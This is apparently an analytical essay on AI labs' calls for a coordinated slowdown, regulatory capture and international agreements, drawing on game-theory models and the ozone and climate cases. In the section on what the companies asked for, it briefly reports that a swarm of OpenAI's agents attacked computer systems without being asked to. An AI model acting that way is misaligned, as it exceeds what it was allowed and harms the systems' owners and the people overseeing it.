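The numbers are based on the assumption that a lab gains a lot by going fast alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of racing and overlook how it provokes rivals to race too. If the only fast lab got 5 instead of 8, each lab would choose to be careful as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The labs would then need a way to check on each other more than they would need fines.

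### What happens to safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing teams would cut safety to build AI first. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each rival, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

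Suppose no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

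With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

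Knowledge also makes the race more dangerous. The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. When everyone's capability is public and e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.3 or less.

A leading lab could cite the result about the number of teams to defend a rule that removes its rivals, and the model would support it. But the model measures only the risk of disaster and leaves out the higher prices and concentrated power that fewer labs might bring. It also assumes that one winner takes everything, while today's labs release new AI systems every few months and overtake one another.

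In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival firms that can react to each other over time. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

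The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh express this danger as a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. When it is above 1, a safe pace is stable and constant racing is not. Between the thresholds, either outcome is stable, so the firms may get stuck in a race even though both would prefer to slow down. In one example in this range, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing earned about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced too.

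Secrecy is harmful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the longer a firm can hide its newest AI systems, the further ahead it can get before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so knowledge about rivals can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same knowledge to catch a cheat and retaliate, which makes their model a better guide to a lasting agreement between labs. Outside evaluators might prevent both hidden cheating and the temptation to cut corners if they confirmed that each lab was keeping its promises without revealing how close the labs were to one another.

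In this model, even firms that care only about profit can support slowing down, so a lab's support for it does not by itself show concern for the public. The model also suggests that commercial interest does not restrain firms enough, because a firm counts only its own losses from a disaster and may keep racing at a level of danger that the public would reject.

### What the companies asked for

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on labs to improve their models more slowly. He wants each company to have embedded evaluators first. Labs in democracies would then agree on common limits, some of which would need government support to be legal under competition law. After that, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support.

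Within a short time, Anthropic came to support much stricter rules. In 2025 and early 2026, it backed state laws that mainly required labs to disclose their safety practices. Amodei then called for mandatory testing, saying the risks had become clear. In his September essay, he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to.

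Anthropic's business grew over the same period. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was about to go public. It went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The risks and the company's lead grew together, so the timing of its requests is consistent with either motive.

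Who gains from a limit depends on its form. The leader stays ahead if every lab may improve only at a certain speed, but the others can catch up if no lab may go beyond what safety research can handle, because the leader has to wait. In his essay, Amodei mostly describes limits on the rate of progress, and promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That wording would reassure Anthropic's investors, but it would also help persuade other labs to join.

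Gonzalez's *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called for American regulation and an agreement between the United States and China, and said OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly grown in two months. A company in this position might welcome an agreed slowdown or want to speed up to catch Anthropic. Google can wait more easily because it earns most of its money from advertising.

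Meta refused to join, and Zuckerberg said each company should make sure its own technology was safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026). At the time, a limit on speed would have kept Meta behind. Less than a month later, its Muse models reached the frontier. In *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) thought this ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown, because one company that doesn't comply can ruin it. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives more reason for hope, because even in its cooperative outcome, a firm that is behind races until it catches up and only then slows down. If Zuckerberg still opposes limits now that Meta has caught up, having been behind can't fully explain his opposition.

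Nvidia's interests differ from the labs'. It sells chips to all of them, so it gains nothing when one drives out another, and it loses sales if they all buy fewer chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in September that no new laws were necessary and that companies should run as fast as they could (Stanciuc, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, 2026). *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he suggested the labs' alarm about cyberattacks was also a sales pitch.

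Huang said in August that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Dina (2026) reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August* that by mid-September Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. The two statements can be consistent, since a lab could lose control of a system without ending the world. But his emphasis changed just as the idea of voluntary pacing was turning into a demand for binding limits.

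Venture investors mostly present themselves as defenders of small companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Horowitz considers open models vital for security, innovation and competition, and discussed efforts to restrict them in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). Many start-ups build on open models, so these restrictions could hurt the companies his firm invests in. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, doubts that the investors' concern for small companies is sincere, because Andreessen has been on Meta's board for years.

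Amodei wants governments to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, a rule that would be much harsher for developers of open models than for Anthropic. Anthropic could comply by switching off access to its closed models, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The rule could therefore give Anthropic an unfair advantage, but its harsher effect on open models could also reflect a real difference in risk.

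Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). If he is right, his shares in Anthropic would probably gain value, which makes his warning more credible than the same warning from a competitor. But he also co-founded the software company Palantir and may have other investments that the rules would hurt.

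### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Labs have also made their own safety policies depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of the same year had a similar provision, because Anthropic reasoned that it would add little danger if a rival already posed the same risk. If it used the provision, Anthropic said, it would acknowledge the risk and urge the US government to act.

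In the example of the two labs, such a clause lets a careful lab go fast once its rival has done so, and get a payoff of 3 instead of 1. This could encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace partly because each knows that cheating would start a race. But each lab decides for itself whether a rival has broken the rules, and two labs that wrongly suspect each other could both lower their safeguards. The reasoning about added danger is also doubtful, because a second unsafe model gives an attacker another chance to find one that will help.

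An experiment suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

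Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons. They had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but the data supported neither. The players also risked only their own winnings, while a lab endangers others too. The finding about opponents is still a reason to worry that one careless lab could make the others less careful.

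### Self-interest or sincere concern

Under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, a rule can count as capture regardless of a lab's motive. But motive helps predict what a lab will do when its position changes. A lab that supports limits only because it is ahead will probably stop supporting them if it falls behind.

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doubts that any company can be trusted to restrain its own industry. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. This is weak evidence of insincerity, because a delay would have cost Anthropic money without slowing any other lab, and Amodei thinks that leaving AI to less careful developers is dangerous too. But the sale also raised a huge amount of money that Anthropic could use to develop AI faster.

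*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) goes further and describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department. It also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic days before the essay was published, said the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put his own estimate at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Coxon had little reason to advertise for a company he had just left. The two statements suggest that the fear inside Anthropic is real, but not that it determines what the company asks of governments.

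Evidence helps distinguish sincere worry from self-interest only if one motive makes it much more likely than the other does. Suppose 80 per cent of sincerely worried leading labs would publish a call to slow down, and so would 60 per cent of purely self-interested ones. Someone who started with even odds and saw a lab publish such a call should put the chance that it is sincere at only 57 per cent. Suppose also that 30 per cent of sincere labs would hold back a finished, profitable model for six months while their rivals released theirs, but only 3 per cent of self-interested labs would. Seeing a lab do this should raise the chance from even odds to 91 per cent.

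Amodei's promise to let in evaluators falls between the two. It carries some risk of embarrassment, and Anthropic made it without waiting for other labs. But Karpf notes that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. The promise would be more convincing if Anthropic asked for penalties that could stop its own releases, supported a limit that let its rivals catch up, or helped make tests cheap enough for small companies. The amendments it seeks in private should also match its public proposals. If another lab overtakes Anthropic, supporting limits will hurt Anthropic's business more, and it will be easier to see how much its support depended on being ahead.

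## How capture in one country can block an agreement among many

Even if every lab would welcome a shared limit, governments have to make it binding, and if the labs are in different countries, several governments have to agree. The third premise of the argument about capture is that companies' influence over national rules makes such agreements weaker or less likely. Economists and political scientists have modelled this problem for decades, mostly for trade and the environment. Their models help to explain when one captured government can block an agreement.

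### A rule that pays only if all three countries adopt it

Suppose countries A, B and C are each considering a law that requires labs to test their models for dangerous abilities. Each time a country adopts the law, all three countries gain 4 each, because the attacks it prevents could have hit any of them. The law also costs the adopting country's industry 10.

| Countries that adopt | Result for each adopter | Result for each other country |
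| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 − 10 = 2 | – |

No country adopts the law alone, because it would lose 6. If all three adopt it, each gains 2. But C would gain 8 if only A and B adopted it. No world government can make C keep a promise, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member must prefer to stay in it, given how the others would react if it left.

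Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, was pessimistic about how much such treaties can achieve. A simpler model from Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, fits the example exactly. If C leaves, A and B drop the law and C gets nothing. This threat is credible because A and B would each lose 2 by keeping the law without C, so C stays and gains 2.

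With a fourth country, D, the threat stops working. If all four adopted the law, each would gain 6. But if D left, A, B and C would still gain 2 each by keeping it, so D could safely leave and get 12 without bearing the cost. In Barrett's model, the number of countries that sign is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here the ratio is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so three countries sign however many there are.

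Under the same formula, a cheaper law can attract fewer members. If the law cost 6 instead of 10, A, B and C would each gain 6 from a full agreement, but only two would sign, because two countries could then profit from the law without the third. Barrett concluded that nearly 200 countries can fully cooperate in this way only when they have little to gain from it. His model assumes that countries are identical and can only say yes or no, and he notes that trade threats can sometimes hold a larger agreement together.

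### How lobbying changes one government's answer

So far, we have assumed that each government weighs its industry's losses like anyone else's. *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) models politicians who care about both voters' welfare and contributions from industries, which offer amounts that depend on the policy the government chooses. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (Grossman and Helpman, 1995) extends the model to two governments that either set tariffs separately or negotiate them.

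Suppose C's government values a unit of public welfare twice as much as a unit of campaign money. Joining the agreement would bring C a net gain of 2, which the government values as much as 4 in contributions. C's industry would lose 10 if the government joined, so it can offer the government 5 to refuse, and both will be better off than if C had joined.

The industry weight, λ, expresses this as the value a government places on a unit of industry profit relative to a unit of general welfare, so λ = 1 means no special favour. C's government counts each unit lost as 2, plus 1 more if the industry loses it, because the industry would pay that much to avoid the loss. Its industry weight is therefore 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5.

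A government accepts the agreement only if 12 is at least 10λ, that is, if λ is at most 1.2. With λ = 1.5, C's government weighs a benefit of 12 against a cost of 15 and refuses. Without C, A and B would each get a benefit of 8 at a cost of 10, so they drop the law too. Each country loses the net gain of 2 it would have had, although nobody lobbied A or B. This is capture by the two-part definition, since C's public is worse off and C's government would have joined without the industry's offer.

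Companies that operate in several countries can choose which government to lobby. Grossman and Helpman found that, in a version of their model where industries can also give money to foreign politicians, all the money goes to the government that is easier to sway. This matters a great deal if a single refusal ends the agreement. If each of three governments has an independent 20 per cent chance of giving in to lobbying against the agreement, the chance that all three accept it is 51 per cent.

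The risk is lower if another country can take C's place. If D is also willing to join and any three of the four are enough, the chance of an agreement rises to 82 per cent. One captured government can block an agreement only if the others need it to take part. For many environmental problems, dozens of countries may be interchangeable, but an agreement on frontier AI that excluded either the United States or China would leave out many of the leading labs.

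Grossman and Helpman also found that opposing industries' lobbying partly cancels out in trade talks, though this may not apply to AI safety. A steelmaker in one country wants protection, while its foreign rival wants access to the same market. If the two are equally powerful, prices and output end up the same as under free trade. But labs in A, B and C may all want to avoid the same test. If all three governments have λ = 1.5, each compares 12 with 15, and their industries' influence adds up.

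### How much governments favour industry

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, used 1983 data on US import barriers other than tariffs to estimate how much weight the government gave to contributions. They compared industries that had political lobbies with those that didn't. The pattern broadly fitted Grossman and Helpman's model, but the government seemed to put a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and only 0.02 on contributions. This implies an industry weight of about 1.02, far below the 1.2 needed to block the agreement in the example.

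With a weight of λ = 1.02, lobbying would block only agreements that were barely worth making. If the testing law cost 11.9 instead of 10, for instance, the government would refuse it, but each country would lose only 0.1 as a result. This is evidence against the idea that campaign money alone regularly destroys valuable agreements.

However, this evidence covers only one country's import barriers in one year. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, point out that some governments care more about general welfare than others do, so another country could give industry much more weight. Goldberg and Maggi excluded tariffs because countries negotiate them jointly, and said that testing the model of trade talks would require data on lobbying in the rest of the world. Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale*, also disputed the model itself, objecting that it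 essentially lets lobbies set the agenda and leaves out how legislatures pass trade policy.

The estimate also covers only influence through money. A lab that hides bad test results makes officials think the testing law would achieve less, without making them care more about the lab's profits. The industry weight doesn't measure this kind of influence.

### Bargaining with a government that can't say yes

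A and B could pay C to join. Each gains 2 if the agreement survives, so together they can afford to pay up to 4. C's government compares 12 from joining with 15 from staying out, so it will join if they pay 3 into its treasury, which leaves A and B a gain of 1 to share. If λ is above 1.6, the payment to the treasury would have to be more than 4, which is more than A and B can afford.

Paying C's industry directly would be cheaper, because the government counts each unit the industry receives as 1.5. A payment of 2 would be enough, and a payment of 4 would be enough for any λ up to 2. But companies that expect to be paid for their government's reluctance have a reason to encourage it.

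*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes negotiations like these as two-level games. A leader bargains with foreign governments and also with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home, and needs a deal that both sides will accept. Putnam called the set of deals that would win enough support at home the "win-set". Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

Without industry influence, C would accept any deal in the range from paying the others 2 to receiving 4 from them. With λ = 1.5, it accepts only if it receives at least 3. C's smaller win-set makes an agreement less likely but improves C's terms if one is reached. Putnam noted that negotiators exploit this by saying they would like to accept a proposal but could never get it approved at home.

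If A and B pay C the 3, C ends up with a net gain of 5, compared with 2 if its government had been impartial and joined without payment. The industry's influence then benefits C as a whole but harms the public in A and B, so whether it counts as capture depends on whose interests one considers. C's government is taking a risk, though, because C gets nothing if A and B decide not to pay. Grossman and Helpman found a similar paradox in trade wars, where a government that neglects the public interest may serve voters well because foreign governments know it will defend its industry aggressively.

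Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep its word but can't get approval at home. Either can ruin an agreement, and fear of either can stop countries from making one. In the US, an industry can block a treaty by persuading 34 of the 100 senators to oppose it. Putnam expected groups that would bear concentrated costs to have special influence over ratification, and AI labs would bear much of the cost of a testing law.

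Approval in Putnam's sense can take the form of cooperation as well as a vote. His example is a debtor country whose trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that the government has agreed with foreign lenders. Labs could have similar power over a safety agreement if inspectors needed their engineers' help to understand a model.

### Why a refusal doesn't prove capture

A government can reject the agreement without any industry influence. Suppose C's officials carefully study the testing law and conclude that each adopter would produce a benefit of 3, not 4. A full agreement would then give C a benefit of 9 at a cost of 10, so even a government with λ = 1 would refuse. A and B would see the same refusal, and the agreement would collapse in the same way.

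The chief objection to using the model as evidence of capture is that governments can refuse an agreement for reasons other than lobbying. A government may doubt that others will comply, or fear that a military rival would benefit. Anyone who already thinks the agreement is worthwhile will be tempted to attribute every refusal to lobbying.

Offers can reveal more than a refusal does. The table compares how the sceptical government and the one with λ = 1.5 would respond.

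| Offer | Sceptical government (benefit 3, λ = 1) | Industry-friendly government (benefit 4, λ = 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original agreement | Refuses (9 against 10) | Refuses (12 against 15) |
| New evidence that the benefit is 4 | Accepts (12 against 10) | Still refuses (12 against 15) |
| 2.5 paid to the treasury | Accepts (11.5 against 10) | Refuses (14.5 against 15) |
| 2.5 paid to the industry | Accepts (9 against 7.5) | Accepts (12 against 11.25) |

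The clearest sign that a government is captured rather than sceptical is that it turns down money for the public but accepts the same amount for companies. A sceptical government wouldn't do this, because it cares equally about both. Demands for exemptions can also be a sign of capture. If officials say that a test is useless but agree to it once it exempts their own country's largest lab, they probably didn't object to the test itself.

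Even this shows only that the government favours its industry, which it may do for strategic reasons rather than because of lobbying. The counterfactual test requires evidence that companies' influence raised the weight the government gives to industry. It would help to compare the government's position with those of similar governments that had the same information but less contact with labs.

The sceptical government might also be subject to information capture, even though λ = 1. This would be the case if its officials estimated the benefit at 3, and so refused, only because labs had withheld alarming test results. Checking for this requires knowing where the estimate came from. If advisers with independent access to the models had put the benefit at 4 but the government had used a lower figure from a trade association, that would be a strong sign of influence.

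A government's public statements are weak evidence of why it accepts or refuses an agreement. Putnam describes how the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted in 1978 as if other countries were forcing him to stimulate the economy, although he privately favoured doing so. A government can also blame its legislature or companies for a refusal it wanted anyway.

### Regulatory arbitrage and pressure from abroad

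An agreement that can survive without C may still fail through regulatory arbitrage, in which business moves to places with weaker rules. Suppose the testing law costs each country only 7 and brings A and B a benefit of 8 each when they adopt it without C, so each gains 1. If customers then switch to untested models from C, and A's and B's industries each lose another 2, the cost to each country rises to 9 and A and B give up the law.

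C's industry has gained up to 4 in new business, so it has more reason to keep C out of the agreement. A is also still exposed to the risk if the weights of a model trained in C spread worldwide. Barrett mentions that negotiators of the agreement to protect the ozone layer had to stop production from moving to countries that hadn't signed.

How easily labs can escape a rule depends on what triggers it. If a law applies only where models are trained, labs can avoid it by moving the training, but that doesn't work against the EU AI Act, which applies to any model on the European market. A lab can still threaten to withhold its products from Europe, and officials may give in without checking whether the threat is real.

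Governments can also put pressure on each other. If C's government threatens A with tariffs that would cost A 3, A will leave an agreement that brings it only 2, so C's industry could weaken A's safety rules without lobbying A. A and B could also threaten to keep C's models out of their markets. A government that favours its companies is more sensitive to threats against them. If exclusion would cost C's labs 2 in profit, a government with λ = 1.5 would count the loss as 3, exactly enough to make it join.

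But the threat has to be credible. If A and B drop their testing laws after C refuses, they will find it hard to justify excluding C's models for being untested. Customers in A and B may also want those models. As in Barrett's model, a punishment that hurts the countries imposing it may not deter anyone.

### When industry influence helps agreement

Companies that sell worldwide may want governments to agree. Suppose A and B already have testing laws, and C's labs must pass the tests to sell there. Adopting the same law at home might then cost the labs only 2 more, rather than 10. C would gain 4 from adopting it, so even a government with λ = 1.5, which would count the cost as 3, would accept. If a common test replaced three different national ones, the labs might save money overall and lobby for it. A higher industry weight would then make C's government more willing to agree.

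The same companies may push for a weaker common rule. Suppose a strict version would bring each country a benefit of 12 and cost its industry 7, while a lenient one would bring 7 and cost 3. A government with λ = 1 prefers the strict version, which it values at 5 rather than 4. A government with λ = 1.5 prefers the lenient one, which it values at 2.5 rather than 1.5. Industry influence could therefore make an agreement both more likely and less useful, and the number of countries that sign would not show the loss in usefulness.

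Disagreement within a country can help as well. Imagine a legislature of 100 members who must vote yes or no on whatever their government negotiates, either an agreement on testing or one on licensing. Putnam gives an example with these proportions:

- 45 members want testing but would rather have no agreement than licensing.
- 45 want licensing but would rather have no agreement than testing.
- 10 prefer licensing but would accept either.

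Each agreement would get 55 votes, so the government could accept whichever one other countries prefer. If 90 members wanted only testing, licensing would fail and the government would have less room to negotiate. Labs that lobby for different safety rules could divide a legislature as in the first case. But if the labs persuaded most members that any agreement was worse than none, both proposals would fail.

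Putnam found that such divisions made agreement possible at the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Japan, West Germany and the United States all changed policies. In each government, a powerful minority had already wanted the change, and foreign pressure helped it win. A lab that supports a safety treaty could play a similar role to these minorities, even if its motive is to restrain a competitor.

When the industry weight is added to Barrett's model, governments' bias towards industry can lead more countries to sign. When the testing law costs 6, only two of the three countries sign, because A and B would keep the law even if C left. Suppose all three governments have λ = 1.5, so each counts the cost as 9. A and B would no longer keep the law without C, since 8 is less than 9. Their threat to walk away is now credible, so C can't get the benefits for free. It joins, and each country gains 6.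 The industry's influence isn't capture here, because the public is better off. This result depends on the exact numbers, and if λ were above 2 in every country, none would sign.

### Simulations of regulators and developers

Some researchers have studied AI regulation with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with three roles. A user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules.

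In one version, the developer and the regulator each get 4 if the user adopts the system, safe or not. Being safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, monitoring lowers the regulator's by 0.5, and the fine for an unsafe system is 1.5. Under a strict regulator, a developer gets 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe. But if developers are safe, the regulator gains 0.5 by no longer monitoring them, and a developer can then get 4 by being unsafe. In the evolutionary version, the usual outcome is that users adopt AI, developers cut corners and regulators do nothing. Rewarding the regulator for catching unsafe developers can change this, but only if the reward exceeds what the regulator loses by monitoring and punishing them.

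Users can also change it by adopting AI only when the regulator has a reputation for being strict. A lenient regulator then gets nothing, so regulators do better by monitoring as long as the cost is low. If monitoring costs 5, a regulator overseeing a safe developer loses 1 by being strict, so it does better by doing nothing.

Buscemi and colleagues then had language models play the three roles, using GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. The models were generally less trusting and less cooperative than the evolutionary players. In single-round games where users' trust depended on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o moved towards trust, strict regulation and safe development, while users played by Mistral Large showed little trust. These results are poor evidence about how human officials would behave, because they changed with the choice of language model. Both models are also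 now well behind the leading ones.

In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) extended a game to include commentators, such as journalists, who can investigate developers or regulators before advising users. Commentators gain reputation from good advice and lose it from bad advice, but investigating costs money. Suppose half of all uninformed advice is wrong, and a commentator gains 4 for correct advice and loses 2 for wrong advice. In this game, investigating is then worthwhile only if it costs less than 3. Balabanova and colleagues concluded that the media can partly substitute for regulation if high-quality commentary is affordable and well rewarded.

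In both games the rules are fixed, and only their enforcement varies. Companies can't lobby to change the rules, offer a regulator a job or hide test results. A safe developer earns 3.5 under a strict regulator, but it could earn 4 by being unsafe under a lenient one. It would pay up to 0.5 for leniency, but it can't make that offer in the game. The regulator does gain when more people use AI, even unsafe AI, so it has a reason to be lenient without any lobbying.

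Both games also have only one regulator, so no government can refuse an agreement or attract labs with weaker rules. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for the field, still lists how firms, users and regulators together shape safety and the concentration of power as an open question. To test the argument about capture and coordination, a simulation would need at least two countries, companies that can influence their governments, and an agreement that either government can reject.

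## Industry influence on earlier international agreements

In the three-country model, lobbying in one country can make an agreement among all three fail. Agreements on the ozone layer, climate change and bank capital have records long enough to check whether something similar has happened. Scholars study these cases partly because companies were so heavily involved, so the cases can show how industry influence works but not how often it decides the result.

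### Ozone: DuPont changes sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont owned nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs and wanted to keep selling them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont helped to fund research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

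Large consumer brands stopped using CFCs in spray cans, and the United States banned most such uses from 1978. European governments rejected this approach, so DuPont's European rivals kept their aerosol business. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban and were left with spare capacity and low prices. DuPont therefore had good reason to fear another rule that bound only American companies.

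In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits on CFCs to other uses. The threat of further regulation faded under the Reagan administration, and DuPont stopped its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The EPA began to call for drastic cuts, and DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. The treaty has halted 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

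DuPont attributes its 1988 decision to stop making CFCs to the scientific consensus. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and knew that few companies could make them. Customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

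DuPont did not have substitutes for CFCs ready before the treaty, according to Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations. He told Grist (2011) that the popular story, in which DuPont had them ready and used the treaty to beat its European competitors, is wrong. In 1979, and again in 1986, DuPont reported that several chemicals might work but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. In 1986 American producers had endorsed only something like a freeze on emissions, and they "screamed bloody murder" when the US delegation then argued for eliminating CFCs. Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews at ICI, a British competitor whose executives had reason to see the treaty as an American trick.

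Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, checked this account against patent records. She tracked 14 potential substitutes and compared them with industrial chemicals that had no connection to ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not growing. After the treaty, the number rose by about 400 per cent by her main method and 135 per cent by another. Companies with finished inventions to protect would probably have rushed to patent them once the treaty was signed, but the increase was gradual. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont had patented a process for making HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1980. These findings are compatible because companies that knew how to make a molecule still had to test whether it was toxic and adapt equipment to use it.

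The hope of selling substitutes cannot by itself explain why DuPont changed sides, because the company had much the same list of candidate chemicals in 1980 as in 1986 and did almost nothing with them in between. The science and the threat of American regulation did change, but their effects are hard to separate because they changed at the same time. In the early 1980s, scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss just as the US government lost interest in regulation. The discovery of the ozone hole then revived both scientific concern and the threat of regulation.

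In the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to deeper cuts than DuPont had endorsed. The company had also preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. But it preferred the Protocol to the stricter American law it otherwise expected, and Maxwell and Briscoe consider its support critical to the outcome.

Producers may have had more influence after 1987. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls this influence "technological power". Governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves, so they depended on companies to tell them which further cuts were feasible. DuPont invested heavily in HCFCs, which harm the ozone layer less than CFCs but still harm it, while ICI moved faster to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. American and European governments then began to disagree about HCFCs in a similar way. DuPont also warned Congress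 that industry could not yet do without HCFCs, which shows that a company can support one safety rule and resist the next. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990.

### Climate: the Global Climate Coalition

According to Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, companies in other industries set up the Global Climate Coalition partly to avoid mandatory cuts like those the Montreal Protocol had just imposed on chemical producers. They wanted any action on carbon emissions to be voluntary. The National Association of Manufacturers founded the coalition in June 1989, and by 1991 it had 79 members. Electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45 per cent of the membership on average, and oil and gas about 15 per cent.

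The coalition disputed climate science, paid for economic studies, ran publicity campaigns and lobbied politicians. In December 1995 its own scientists told it in an internal memorandum that virtually all the arguments of the best-known sceptics were false. It kept telling the public that the science was too uncertain to justify binding limits. An economist who wrote several of its studies later admitted that they had deliberately avoided fully examining the cost of failing to act. An official who read only these studies could have got a reasonable estimate of the cost of cutting emissions without learning how much the cuts would save.

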